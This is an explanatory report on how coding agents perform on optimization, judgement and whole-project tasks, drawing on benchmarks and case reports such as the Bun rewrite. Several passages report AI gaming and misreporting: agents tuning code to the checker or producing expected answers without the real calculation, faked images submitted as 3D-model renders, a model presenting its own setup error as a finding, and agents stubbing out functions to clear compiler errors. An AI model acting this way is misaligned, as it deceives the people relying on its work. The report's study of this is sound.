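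The goal commands in Codex and Claude Code make agents keep working in a similar way, but the MicroPerf-Bench prompt sets no target to work towards. The same models would probably do better if given the 300-millisecond limit and a benchmark to run, though none of these experiments tested that change on its own.

### Stronger models on whole programs

Zhang and colleagues tested no models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests two of the MicroPerf-Bench models alongside several that were current in the autumn. Its 32 tasks are complete, working scientific programs, such as simulations of airflow over a wing. They have no inserted fault and no human repair to match. The agent must preserve a specified calculation and find for itself where time can be saved.

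Agents have eight hours, far more than in MicroPerf-Bench, and a test they can run as often as they like to check correctness and speed. The final score comes from inputs they haven't seen. It is the share of the original running time that the agent saves, so a correct program that runs twice as fast earns 50% and one with wrong output earns nothing. These are the results for six of the 16 agents:

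| Model | Harness | Average running time saved | Tasks at least twice as fast, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Code | 67.4% | 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Code | 59.4% | 22 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Codex | 49.2% | 16 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 47.2% | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Claude Code | 37.9% | 11 |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Code | 34.0% | 12 |

Anthropic's safety filters stopped three of the Opus 5.5 runs, which count as zero. On the other 29 tasks, Opus 5.5 saved 65.6%. Each agent had one scored run per task, so differences of a few points mean little, but Sonnet 5.5's lead over the two MicroPerf-Bench models is far larger than that.

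Most agents kept the programs correct, and 472 of the 512 results passed every check. But the weaker agents repeated the main failure seen in MicroPerf-Bench, making correct edits that barely improved speed. Among the fourteen agents other than the two Claude models, 125 of 412 correct programs ran less than 1.25 times as fast as the original. Sonnet 5.5 exceeded that threshold on all 32 tasks. The best models may therefore be overcoming this weakness, at least when they have hours to work and a good test.

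Cutting the checkout time from 900 to 300 milliseconds is also a 67% reduction. Sonnet 5.5's average suggests that improvements of this size are now ordinary for a frontier agent, although some of its tasks must have fallen well short of the average. The comparison is also loose because each of these programs runs on a single machine and the agent can repeat exactly the same calculation after every edit, whereas the shop's delay has several sources and varies with traffic.

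Liu and colleagues also found a reason to hand over the whole goal instead of its parts. When they replayed agents' changes one by one, one change to a quantum-computing program made it 1.01 times as fast on its own and 6.4 times as fast once another change was in place. If an engineer had split the goal and delegated that change as a separate task, the benchmark would have shown a 1% gain, and a sensible reviewer might have rejected the change. An agent with the whole goal can try the two together. Interactions like this may be rare, since the replays covered only a few programs, but judging each small task by itself can miss them.

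### How far to trust a measured speed-up

GSO, SWE-fficiency and a third benchmark, SWE-Perf, take their tasks from the history of open-source libraries and compare the agent's change with one that a human programmer made for the same purpose. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) checked whether the human changes are a stable basis for comparison. They ran all 740 changes three times on each of four types of cloud computer and counted how many met their benchmark's standard every time.

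On SWE-fficiency, 411 of 498 tasks did, compared with 39 of 102 on GSO and 11 of 140 on SWE-Perf. SWE-Perf scores are weak evidence in either direction because the median human change altered the running time by only 0.03%, which leaves agents almost nothing to match. On the other two benchmarks, the median human change cut the running time by more than half, so a large gap between two agents probably reflects a real difference, even though many individual GSO tasks are unstable.

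Small gaps between agents' scores are less reliable. Eight agents appear in both the GSO and SWE-fficiency rankings, and the two rankings order 9 of the 28 possible pairs differently. This is partly because of how the scores are calculated. On SWE-fficiency, an agent's ten worst tasks carry between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight in its score, so a few bad results can outweigh hundreds of good ones.

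Chen and colleagues then looked at the best result from any of ten publicly listed agents on each of the 450 stable tasks in GSO and SWE-fficiency. At least one agent matched or beat the human programmer on 384 tasks (85.3%), and at least one made the program faster on all but one task. No single agent comes close to that record, because it combines the best result for each task, chosen after all the agents have run. Still, it suggests that few of these repairs are beyond every agent, and that a company that ran several agents and kept the fastest correct version would get closer to an expert's result than the agents' individual scores imply.

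That strategy depends on a benchmark that agents cannot satisfy by other means. Cui and colleagues gave seven agents 12 deliberately inefficient programs to speed up, and a few of the first-round results were implausibly good. One agent had left the checking program alone but studied how it ran the code, then rewritten the code to suit those conditions. On an equation-solving task, agents built on GPT-5.5 and on the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 independently found the same way to produce the expected answers without the intended calculation. Cui and colleagues discarded the results they judged to be shortcuts and ran those agents again under stricter instructions.

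The researchers saw shortcuts most often with GPT-5.5, but they inspected a limited number of runs and don't report how often shortcuts occurred. Excluding invalid results, the two agents using GPT-5.5 still came first on eight of the 12 tasks between them. They typically made the programs eight or nine times as fast, partly because the programs were designed to be slow.

Shortcuts can be hard to tell apart from good engineering. A cache that speeds up a hundred of the web shop's products is a sensible fix if those products account for most of its sales, but worthless if they merely happen to be the ones in the benchmark. The code looks the same in both cases. Cui and colleagues would count an improvement only if it holds up when the data changes. The shop could apply that rule by withholding some recorded orders from the agent and using them for the final measurement, much as Accelerate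 Bench does with its hidden inputs.

### A race against one number

Some of the best evidence on the most capable models comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a programming contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time. According to METR (2026), 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, cutting the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. An agent that enters is competing with specialists who have already found the easy savings.

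METR (2026) uses a constrained version, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, to assess models before their release. In September it tested Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. METR judged the model "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", based mainly on its strong performance on this speedrun and information from Anthropic, which could also review and edit the published summary. METR thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain about this.

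The AI company Prime Intellect ran agents in a related contest, where the aim was to reach the standard in fewer training steps. The agents could change only some settings and the optimizer, the rule by which a model adjusts itself during training. The company's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in which GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 made about 10,000 training runs and used some 14,000 hours on high-end Nvidia chips. Opus 4.7 reached the standard in 2,930 steps, against a human baseline of 2,990.

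Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, a later comparison of 18 models, measures how much of the gap to the human record each model closed. Anthropic's Fable 5 closed 81.7% and reached 2,726 steps, while GLM-5.2 closed 20.3% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro closed 12.3%. The two weaker models were also tested on MicroPerf-Bench, where they scored at most 42.0, which is another sign that MicroPerf-Bench's results understate what frontier agents can do.

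It is less certain how much of this carries over to a slow checkout. In the speedrun, the agent knows which program to work on, and a single number shows whether each attempt helped. Models do best under those conditions. The commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports that METR found Mythos 5.1 superior to public models especially on tasks with clear, continuous measures and objective feedback. A good test copy of the checkout offers the same kind of feedback, measured in milliseconds, but the agent first has to work out which service is causing the delay. The optimizer contest doesn't test that step. It also allows thousands of failed experiments, which the shop could tolerate on a test copy but not on the live site, where a failure could lose it orders.

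## Tests with vague goals or results that are hard to check

The NanoGPT speedrun gives an agent one number to reduce, but most requests at a company don't. A manager who asks an agent to keep customers from leaving at checkout still has many choices to make, such as whether the shop may spend more on servers or show prices that are an hour out of date. The manager may have no view on these questions until the agent makes the wrong choice.

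Suppose a request leaves three choices open, and the agent guesses each one as the manager would have 90% of the time. If the guesses are independent, it gets all three right 73% of the time. With ten open choices, it gets them all right only 35% of the time. Real guesses aren't independent, and many wrong ones do little harm, but a vaguer request still gives the agent more chances to build something the manager didn't want.

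The result of a vague request also takes longer to check, which affects how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt many tasks, scores the attempts, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Scoring has to be quick because training takes so many attempts. A test suite can score a thousand versions of the checkout code overnight, but the developer would need weeks of sales figures to score each attempt at keeping customers. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, gives choosing a new research direction as another case where reinforcement learning is hard to apply.

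The pattern of recent progress fits this explanation. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, the research group Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks without automatic checks. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that most benchmarks, like METR's January suite, also favour tasks that are easy to check. Some researchers have therefore started to withhold information from agents or to have people grade the work.

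### Whether agents notice what is missing

An agent given an incomplete request can ask for the missing information or guess, sometimes without noticing that it is guessing. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) removes information from SWE-bench Verified problems and tests separately whether models notice the gap, ask a useful question and use the answer. The models struggled to tell complete requests from incomplete ones. An agent with this weakness would gain little from an instruction to "ask if anything is missing".

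*Asking What Matters* (April 2026) still describes agents as brittle when instructions are ambiguous, despite rapid improvement. It uses 700 software tasks with missing information and lets the agent question a simulated user once, before starting work. It identifies which information matters most using Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each item's contribution over every order in which the items could arrive.

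Suppose an agent repairs the checkout in 20% of attempts when it knows neither how to reproduce the delay nor the 300-millisecond limit. It succeeds in 40% if it knows only how to reproduce the delay, 30% if it knows only the limit, and 80% if it knows both. Learning how to reproduce the delay adds 20 points if the agent learns it first and 50 if it already knows the limit, so its value is the average, 35 points. The same calculation gives 25 points for the limit. *Asking What Matters* also studies which questions users can answer, because a question helps only if the user knows the answer. A shop manager can say whether an hour-old price is acceptable, but probably not which database query is slow.

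*SWE-Clar* (October 2026) is closer to a real commission. The agent plays a freelancer with a simulated client, and in the first phase it may inspect files and ask questions but not build anything. Its instructions tell it to treat the behaviour of existing code as evidence, not proof, of what the client wants, and to avoid sending a long generic questionnaire. Because the instructions also tell the agent to ask questions, the test measures how well agents ask them, but not whether they would think to ask when an engineer sets a goal and leaves.

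*Ambig-SWE* lists poor results, wasted computing and safety risks from misused tools as possible consequences of a wrong guess. The harm depends on how soon somebody notices the mistake. If a question takes the engineer five minutes and a wrong guess leads to two hours of rework, asking saves time on average whenever the agent has more than about a 4% chance of guessing wrong. If nobody notices until customers complain that they paid yesterday's price, a 1% chance could justify the interruption. But an engineer who has to answer forty questions about a one-day job gains little over splitting it into smaller tasks, so the agent also needs to know which gaps it can safely fill by itself.

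### Code that passes the tests but not the review

A request can describe a fault clearly but leave out the standards that a project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, expect every contributor to follow. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 changes written by agents, nearly all of which had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified. The agents used five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. The maintainers also reviewed human-written changes, and METR didn't tell them which were which.

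METR had maintainers review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, to estimate how much maintainers' decisions vary. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each agent's acceptance rate by 68%, so an agent whose changes are accepted 34% of the time scores 50%. Even after this adjustment, the agents scored about 24 percentage points higher on the automatic tests than they did with the maintainers. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' changes that passed the tests.

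The maintainers' strictness about small faults doesn't explain the gap. On average, they rated the human changes as 90% of the way to acceptance, so they often rejected those for small faults. But when METR counted an agent's change as a success if the maintainers rated it more than 80% of the way to acceptance, the agents still scored only about half as high as they did on the automatic tests.

Some of the rejected changes failed to solve the reported problem or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The failures became less serious as models improved. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, the acceptance rate hardly changed, but many attempts that would have failed the tests now fell short only on code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's gains were mostly in code quality. METR found that acceptance by maintainers was rising 9.6 points a year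 more slowly than test scores. This is weak evidence that the gap is widening, because the difference shrinks to about four points, well within the margin of error, when only the leading model of each period is counted.

The agents had one attempt each and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR doesn't regard the gap as a fundamental limit and expects that better prompting could remove many of the problems. The web shop, for instance, could write its conventions into the harness's instructions. The jobs in the study were also small, with the original human fixes changing about 17 lines on average. A larger change, such as rebuilding half the checkout, gives a reviewer far more to object to.

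Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, so those tests can reject a different solution that works equally well. METR's maintainers looked for this in a sample of 27 issues and found it in only one, so the tests in that sample were mostly too lenient.

### Designing tests and weighing arguments

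The maintainers had working code to inspect, but the November update by Kinniment and colleagues includes tasks where the whole product is a judgement. In one, agents design new evaluations (tests of what AI models can do), and METR's researchers rate the designs. A good evaluation has to measure something that matters and be hard to pass by taking shortcuts, and its designer may not learn for months whether it does both.

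Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These findings seem to conflict, but METR's bar may be lower than usefulness, perhaps marking a design that is competent but that nobody would choose to run.

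In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The arguments probably came from the dataset described in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025), since METR (2026) used it to test Opus 5.5 in September. The dataset covers questions that nobody can settle by looking up the answer, such as whether utilitarianism is the best moral theory. People who disagree about a conclusion can often agree on whether an objection to it is good. The dataset contains 951 critiques of short texts. Experts rated each critique on how central its target is to the text, how well the attack succeeds and several other qualities.

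One text contains an argument that is supposed to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts. The argument is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". The experts scored this critique close to zero, because the premise only reports what someone believes. Another critique is that the second premise brings in the "ought", since it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The experts gave this one close to full marks. Anthropic's Opus 4, a 2025 model, rated the mistaken first critique as strong. Cooper and colleagues call this a typical failure, in which a model reaches the wrong verdict after little reasoning.

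One of their measures scores models on how they rank critiques of the same text, with larger penalties for worse mistakes. If the experts give three critiques scores of 1.0, 0.3 and 0, and a model swaps the first two, it makes one error of 0.7 in three comparisons, for an error rate of 0.23. In 2025, models that were stronger in general did better, but letting a model reason at length before answering usually didn't help.

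One person supplied 946 of the dataset's 1,458 ratings, so a low score shows disagreement with only a very small group of raters. Critiques written by models also tend to be weak and easy to recognise, so a model could score well just by detecting their style. A poor result is therefore more informative than a good one. Engineers need the same skill when a colleague objects that a cache would show customers outdated prices, and they have to decide whether that rules out the plan or only calls for a shorter storage time.

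In June, METR had seen Mythos 5 show poor judgement in a more practical way, choosing poor measures of success and prioritising the wrong information on an open-ended research task. An agent that did this at the web shop might spend a day lowering the average response time when customers were leaving because of the slowest few requests.

### Office work and freelance projects

Epoch AI has tested agents on its own employees' work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The agents had to gather context and use tools, as an employee would. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the results in October against the standards Epoch applies to its staff. The two best of six models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

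Epoch still counts that as a failure, because a manager would reject or send back every one of these pieces of work. The models may also be less than 65% of the way to automating the jobs, since the requirements they met may be the easier ones. They did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work that called for judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. For example, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart after being given many samples of Epoch's graphic style, while an Epoch designer with the same assignment drew a simple one.

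GPT-6 Astra made a more worrying mistake in a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their limit on text length, which nobody had specified in advance, so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return any answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, and someone who read only the report might have believed this wrong conclusion.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with six newer models. None met the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. This result depends partly on which tasks remain in the test. Epoch had already removed basic chart-making because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If it keeps removing tasks as models master them, models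 could go on failing the test while taking over more and more of the office's work.

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and Scale AI, tests AI agents on 240 projects from freelancers on the website Upwork. The projects cover 23 fields, from architecture and animation to data analysis and web applications. Half of them took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the average was 28.9 hours. The agent gets the client's brief and files, and human reviewers compare its work with the freelancer's. They count a project as automated if a reasonable client would accept the agent's version. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the July results, gives the scores up to that month. Anthropic published the November figures when it released Fable 5.2.

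| When | Agent or model | Projects at an acceptable standard |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Between October and July | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | about 21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | about 21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

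Better models explain only part of the rise. In July CAIS used a harness in which a second agent played a demanding client, opened the files, checked them against the brief and sent faulty work back. CAIS says this loop turned extra spending into better work. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models, because it costs more to run. US export controls interrupted its evaluation after 218 projects, but it would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed all the remaining ones.

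The July round also tested the idea behind time horizons, that tasks which take people longer are harder for agents. 新智元 reports that this holds in fields such as programming but did not hold across the index's mix of work. So a working-week horizon on software tasks is a poor guide to which freelance projects an agent can deliver.

CAIS had also hoped to replace its expensive human reviewers with AI ones. The AI reviewers were adjusted to match human verdicts on older models. They ranked the new models in roughly the right order but overestimated GPT-5.5's score by a factor of almost three and Opus 4.8's by a factor of about two and a half. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of a 3D model. A reviewer could detect this only by opening the 3D model in the right software and examining its shape, and agents are still bad at such checks.

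By November, Fable 5.2 was producing acceptable work on two in five freelance projects, but it failed Epoch's standard. This is probably because a freelance client has to tell a stranger everything the job requires, while an Epoch employee already knows the house style and what colleagues will object to. Many requests at the web shop would resemble Epoch's, because people who work together leave out what they all know.

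### A lasting limit or a lag

The argument that judgement will remain a limit is based on how agents are trained. If reinforcement learning drives progress and needs scores that are easy to produce, agents should keep improving fastest on tasks that programs can score. AI reviewers could score other tasks, but a developer who trained a model on verdicts like those in the July round would be rewarding faked images. The agents' uneven results at Epoch fit this argument, as does the finding that long reasoning, which helps so much in mathematics, helped little with rating philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

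On the other reading, agents' judgement is improving in the same way as their programming, but lags behind it. The best evidence is the Remote Labor Index, where people decide what counts as acceptable and the top score has still grown more than sixteenfold in thirteen months. Developers can also train models on some kinds of judgement. Cooper and colleagues collected their expert ratings to make models better at reasoning about questions without a known answer, and *Asking What Matters* includes a method that rewards agents for asking good questions. Better judgement may also come with general ability, since stronger models did better on the philosophical arguments without special training.

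METR's own results are harder to interpret. Its evaluation-design task moved from clearly below the bar to borderline above it within a year, which looks like a lag, but this is based on only two results on a coarse scale. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to stay hard to establish. The study of maintainers found a gap at every level of ability, with no reliable sign of whether it is growing or shrinking. The newest model it tested is more than a year old.

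The evidence favours the lag reading for work that a person can inspect and accept or reject, such as a website, a chart or a code change. Support is much weaker for decisions that prove right or wrong only after months, because none of these tests tracked outcomes for that long. For example, an agent might redesign a shop's checkout page to keep customers from leaving. Reviewers might approve the page the day the agent delivers it, but the shop could still lose customers for a reason that neither they nor the agent considered.

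Missing information is a separate problem, and better judgement would solve only part of it. A more capable agent could infer a good deal from old emails and past decisions. But if nobody at the shop has decided whether customers may see an hour-old price, the agent cannot infer the answer, and someone still has to decide.

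## Case reports of agents running whole software projects

An agent has less to guess when people have already made the decisions, for example in an older version of the program or a published standard. Since January 2026, engineers have given agents several projects of this kind that would take people months or years. Three of the most detailed accounts come from staff of companies that sell coding agents. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, from Cursor, describes building a web browser. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published in February by the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, describes building a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can run. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), published in July, describes moving Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust.

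| | Web browser | C compiler | Bun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Build a browser from scratch | Write a compiler that can build Linux | Translate half a million lines into Rust |
| Agents at once | Hundreds | 16 | Up to 64 |
| Who steered | Planner agents | No planner; Carlini improved the tests | Sumner, for most of the run |
| Time | Close to a week | Two weeks | 11 days |
| Cost | Trillions of tokens (word fragments) | Just under $20,000 | About $165,000 |
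| Result | Over a million lines; displays web pages | 100,000 lines; builds Linux | A million lines; passes all of Bun's tests |
| Known defects | Garbled tab name, badly drawn buttons | Slow output, needs another compiler for some steps | 19 faults, since fixed |

### How agents divide up a project

A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. A million lines of code don't fit, and neither does a record of everything an agent has tried in two weeks, so someone has to divide the project into pieces that each fit into one session. Each new session starts from written notes, because the model retains nothing from earlier ones.

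Cursor first let its agents coordinate as equals through a shared file. According to Plushcap's summary of Cursor's post, this caused bottlenecks and made the agents avoid risky work. Cursor then gave them different roles, in which planners and sub-planners create tasks and workers carry them out without having to think about the whole project. Willison (2026) explains that a judge agent decides at the end of each cycle whether the project is finished. At the web shop, a planner might assign the missing index to one worker and the tax lookups to another.

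The browser worked, but not well. Willison noted that Google's home page looked mostly correct, but the buttons had lost their styling and a huge plus icon floated near one of them. Cursor later reported in *Expanding our long-running agents research preview* that models had failed in predictable ways during the project and it had built a special harness to deal with this. Cursor's January post also lists a rewrite that made video rendering 25 times as fast, a task much closer to the checkout goal than building a new browser.

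Carlini let the agents choose their own work instead of using a planner. Each of the 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 ran in an endless loop, with instructions to break the problem into small pieces, keep track of them and work out what to do next. An agent claimed a piece by saving a small file named after that piece in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same piece, the version-control system git forced the second to choose again. The agents also kept progress notes and lists of failed approaches for later sessions.

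This resembles the design that failed at Cursor. It may have worked for Carlini because there were fewer agents and because the tests made a planner less necessary. Test suites for C compilers contain hundreds of separate cases, and each failing case was a small task that an agent could pick up.

The method stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, because this was effectively one giant test. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini solved this with a new test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault was in that selection, so each agent could look for a different bug in different files. The agents could divide the work themselves when it came with separate tests,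 but they needed a person to find a way to split up a single large one.

Carlini worked mostly on tests and other feedback for the agents. The finished compiler passes 99% of most standard test suites, but its programs run less efficiently than those GCC produces with all optimisations switched off. The code for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PC processors has to fit into 32 kilobytes. The agents' version took up more than 60 kilobytes, so they used GCC for that step. Near the end, new features and fixes often broke existing features, and Carlini tried hard to fix several remaining defects but did not fully succeed.

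Chris Lattner, whose projects include the Swift programming language, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. According to Willison's (2026) summary of the review in *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner thinks coding agents automate implementation and so make design and stewardship more important.

### One run from start to finish

Bun's developers had spent years fixing crashes and memory leaks one by one. Rust's compiler rejects many of the mistakes that cause them. Sumner, who created Bun and joined Anthropic when it bought the project in December 2025, estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to translate it, and that Bun would never have spared them. The agents, running on a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, did it in these steps:

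1. **Writing the rules.** Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Agents then went through the data structures in every file and recorded how long the program should keep each item in memory. Other agents searched both documents for mistakes, and Sumner read them too.
2. **A trial.** Agents translated three of the 1,448 files. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two looked for errors and a fourth applied the corrections.
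3. **Translation.** Two minutes into the full run, agents began undoing each other's work with git commands. Sumner banned those commands and divided the work among four copies of the code. At their peak the agents wrote 1,300 lines a minute, none of which worked yet.
4. **Compiling.** The compiler produced a list of about 16,000 errors, which became the next set of tasks. Some agents made errors disappear by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that took a paragraph to justify.
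5. **Testing.** Bun's tests were written in a third language, TypeScript, so they could check the new version too. Two days after the first run of the full test suite, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.
6. **Merging.** On 14 May every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, tried some commands by hand and accepted the change.

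Sumner watched the agents for most of the 11 days and, when something went wrong, changed their instructions and let them fix the code. Sumner also read a lot of the new code alongside the old, but nobody could check a million lines that way. Confidence in the result therefore rested mainly on the tests, which make over a million checks.

Even these missed some faults. An agent had left in a temporary value that should have been replaced later, which cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, too few for some real projects. The new version nevertheless fixes 128 bugs that remained in the old one and runs common jobs 2 to 5% faster. Claude Code has used it since 17 June, and Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed the change. Daily use by many programmers is stronger evidence than a demonstration, because it would soon have exposed a bad translation.

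Bun's developers had done most of the splitting in this project before the agents started. They had divided the program into files over five years, and the first task list was the list of those files. Sumner also wanted the Rust version split into about 100 parts that could compile separately, which was harder because many parts had circular dependencies. Sumner's own preparation was not enough, so one group of agents had to decide where the interdependent code belonged before another could move it.

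### Projects with less to copy

Few programs have tests as thorough as Bun's. In its guide to large code migrations, Anthropic (2026) describes how Mike Krieger, who co-leads its experimental products group, managed without a ready-made suite. Krieger wanted to move an internal Python tool to TypeScript because packaging it for release took about eight minutes per platform. He had agents run the whole migration, then revised the rules and discarded the result, and kept only the third attempt. The old program's behaviour could be used to check what the new one should do in any situation, so a script ran seven realistic scenarios on both and treated any difference as a bug. Claude then designed a broader set of tests and spent four nights fixing the problems they exposed. The result was 165,000 lines of code, and packaging now takes two seconds.

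Less source material was available for the Craft suite, which appeared on 30 September, because it imitates commercial programs such as Photoshop, Word and Excel, whose code is not public. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) reports 12 applications and 2.6 million lines of code after 12 days. Each application has a file with instructions for agents to work on their own and ask a person only about licensing, publishing or secrets. Press coverage criticised the applications for missing features and heavy memory use, and there is no independent evidence that they match the originals.

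Agents didn't build the suite alone, either. Rupture Brief Tech's *Coding Agents Wrote ArtCraft's First Code Before Outsiders Took Over* (2026) reports on a December preprint by Dominik Sobania and Martin Briesch. Within six weeks, the first seven applications averaged about 300 contributors each. Between 30% and 40% of the suite's recorded changes and pull requests were bug fixes, though the preprint doesn't establish whether people or agents made them.

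Repair can take up much of a small project too. In *Building a research-software catalog with a coding agent* (2026), getting a prototype ready for the public took eight days and 54 recorded changes. The prototype already worked, but most changes in the second phase dealt with one of 25 listed problems, including errors in the published data and weaknesses in the site's security.

Of these projects, an OpenAI team's new internal product was the least like copying existing software. The team spent five months on it without writing any code by hand, according to ZenML's *Extreme Harness Engineering* (2026). Software called Symphony managed the agents, and people no longer reviewed or merged their changes. But the team produced five to ten pull requests per engineer per day, which suggests that engineers were still assigning the work in pieces rather than giving agents the whole goal.

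### The same kind of project as a test

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, tests whether agents can rebuild 25 existing command-line programs in full. The agent can run the original program on any input, read its documentation and study example tests, but it has no access to the source code or the internet. The new program must produce exactly the same output as the original.

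Epoch AI holds back about a third of the tests on average, so an agent cannot succeed by storing the expected answers. A solution counts only if it passes every test, including the hidden ones. Epoch also explicitly told agents to cheat, and none succeeded.

One of the programs is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes the job would take an engineer without AI between 2 and 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests. They missed one rare case in a command for editing dates, which counts as a failure under the benchmark's rule. A model worked on one of the largest programs for 19 days without human help, at a cost of $2,600.

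In MirrorCode, an agent has to devise the structure of a whole program without seeing how the original is organised, whereas Bun's agents translated existing files. A single agent does this, rather than a team of planners and workers, in a simple harness that condenses its earlier work whenever the context window fills up. Agents can therefore decide for themselves how to divide up a project that would take a person weeks, provided they can look up exactly what the finished program should do.

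The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 led the early results with 56% and that every model failed on the most complex programs. The models had probably seen some of the original code in training. Epoch screened for this and found that models succeeded on several programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on some they had memorised. Epoch doubts that memorisation explains most of the results but can't rule out that it helped.

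Newer models do better on at least some jobs of this type. In *We should be more ambitious with the software we build*, the programmer Luu describes how he had been testing agents by having them write a version of zstd, a file compression program. GPT-6 Astra passed all the tests in more than 99% of attempts, at about a dollar each, so Luu had to find harder projects.

### Whether a long project is a bundle of short ones

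Cotra argued in March that a 17-week project often isn't 17 times as hard as a one-week project, which would make Opus 4.7's success with gotree less surprising. Many software projects that take months may be collections of shorter tasks, like METR's thousand maths problems, though each task would take a few weeks. Cotra gives an example from a METR colleague, Tom Cunningham. One person might take ten hours to count the horses mentioned in *Anna Karenina*, but a few hundred people with a page each could finish almost at once. Cunningham therefore suggests measuring a task's difficulty by how long a large team would need.

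In the strongest version of the argument, agents that consistently completed 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on a project of any size. Manager agents would spend their 80 hours dividing up the goal, other agents would do the pieces, and all of them would keep good enough records that no agent had to know the whole project.

"Consistently" is a demanding condition. On the curve used earlier for time horizons, an agent that completes 80-hour tasks four times in five has a 50% horizon of 640 hours, or sixteen working weeks. Even that reliability wouldn't be enough without good tests. A project of 2,000 hours, about a year of one person's work, contains 25 tasks of 80 hours. If the outcomes are independent, agents get all 25 right at the first attempt only 0.4% of the time. With perfect tests, they could redo the failures and would need about 31 attempts in total. But if the tests miss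 one failure in ten, there is a 46% chance that at least one faulty piece gets into the finished program. METR's data also showed that repeated runs of the same task tend to have the same outcome, so some pieces might fail every time.

Cotra thinks the strongest version probably fails for another reason, which is that splitting a large project cleanly could take months. People working on a large project benefit from understanding the whole in ways that task lists don't capture. Suppose agents rebuild the web shop's checkout. One stores tax rates for an hour to save time, while another writes the refund page assuming that rates are always current. Each piece passes its own tests, but on the day a rate changes, some customers get the wrong refund. To prevent this, somebody has to notice that the two tasks are connected before assigning them.

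The case reports support both the argument and the objection. Sixty-four agents could work on Bun at once because most of its files could be handled separately, but sorting out the circular dependencies required a view of the whole program. Carlini's agents made quick progress through separate tests and got stuck on the kernel. Cotra points out that agents are cheaper and more patient than people, so they could keep far more detailed plans and records than any human team would, which may partly make up for the missing overview. Those records wouldn't have helped with the kernel, where the agents' problem was finding a way to divide the work.

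### Which projects people write about

A published case shows that agents completed a project once, but not how often they would succeed. According to Anthropic's guide, the worst outcome of a migration is now having to delete the attempt and start again. Failed attempts therefore do little harm, but they are also easy to leave out of the record. The guide mentions ten migrations completed in a month, but calculating a success rate would require knowing how many developers had started.

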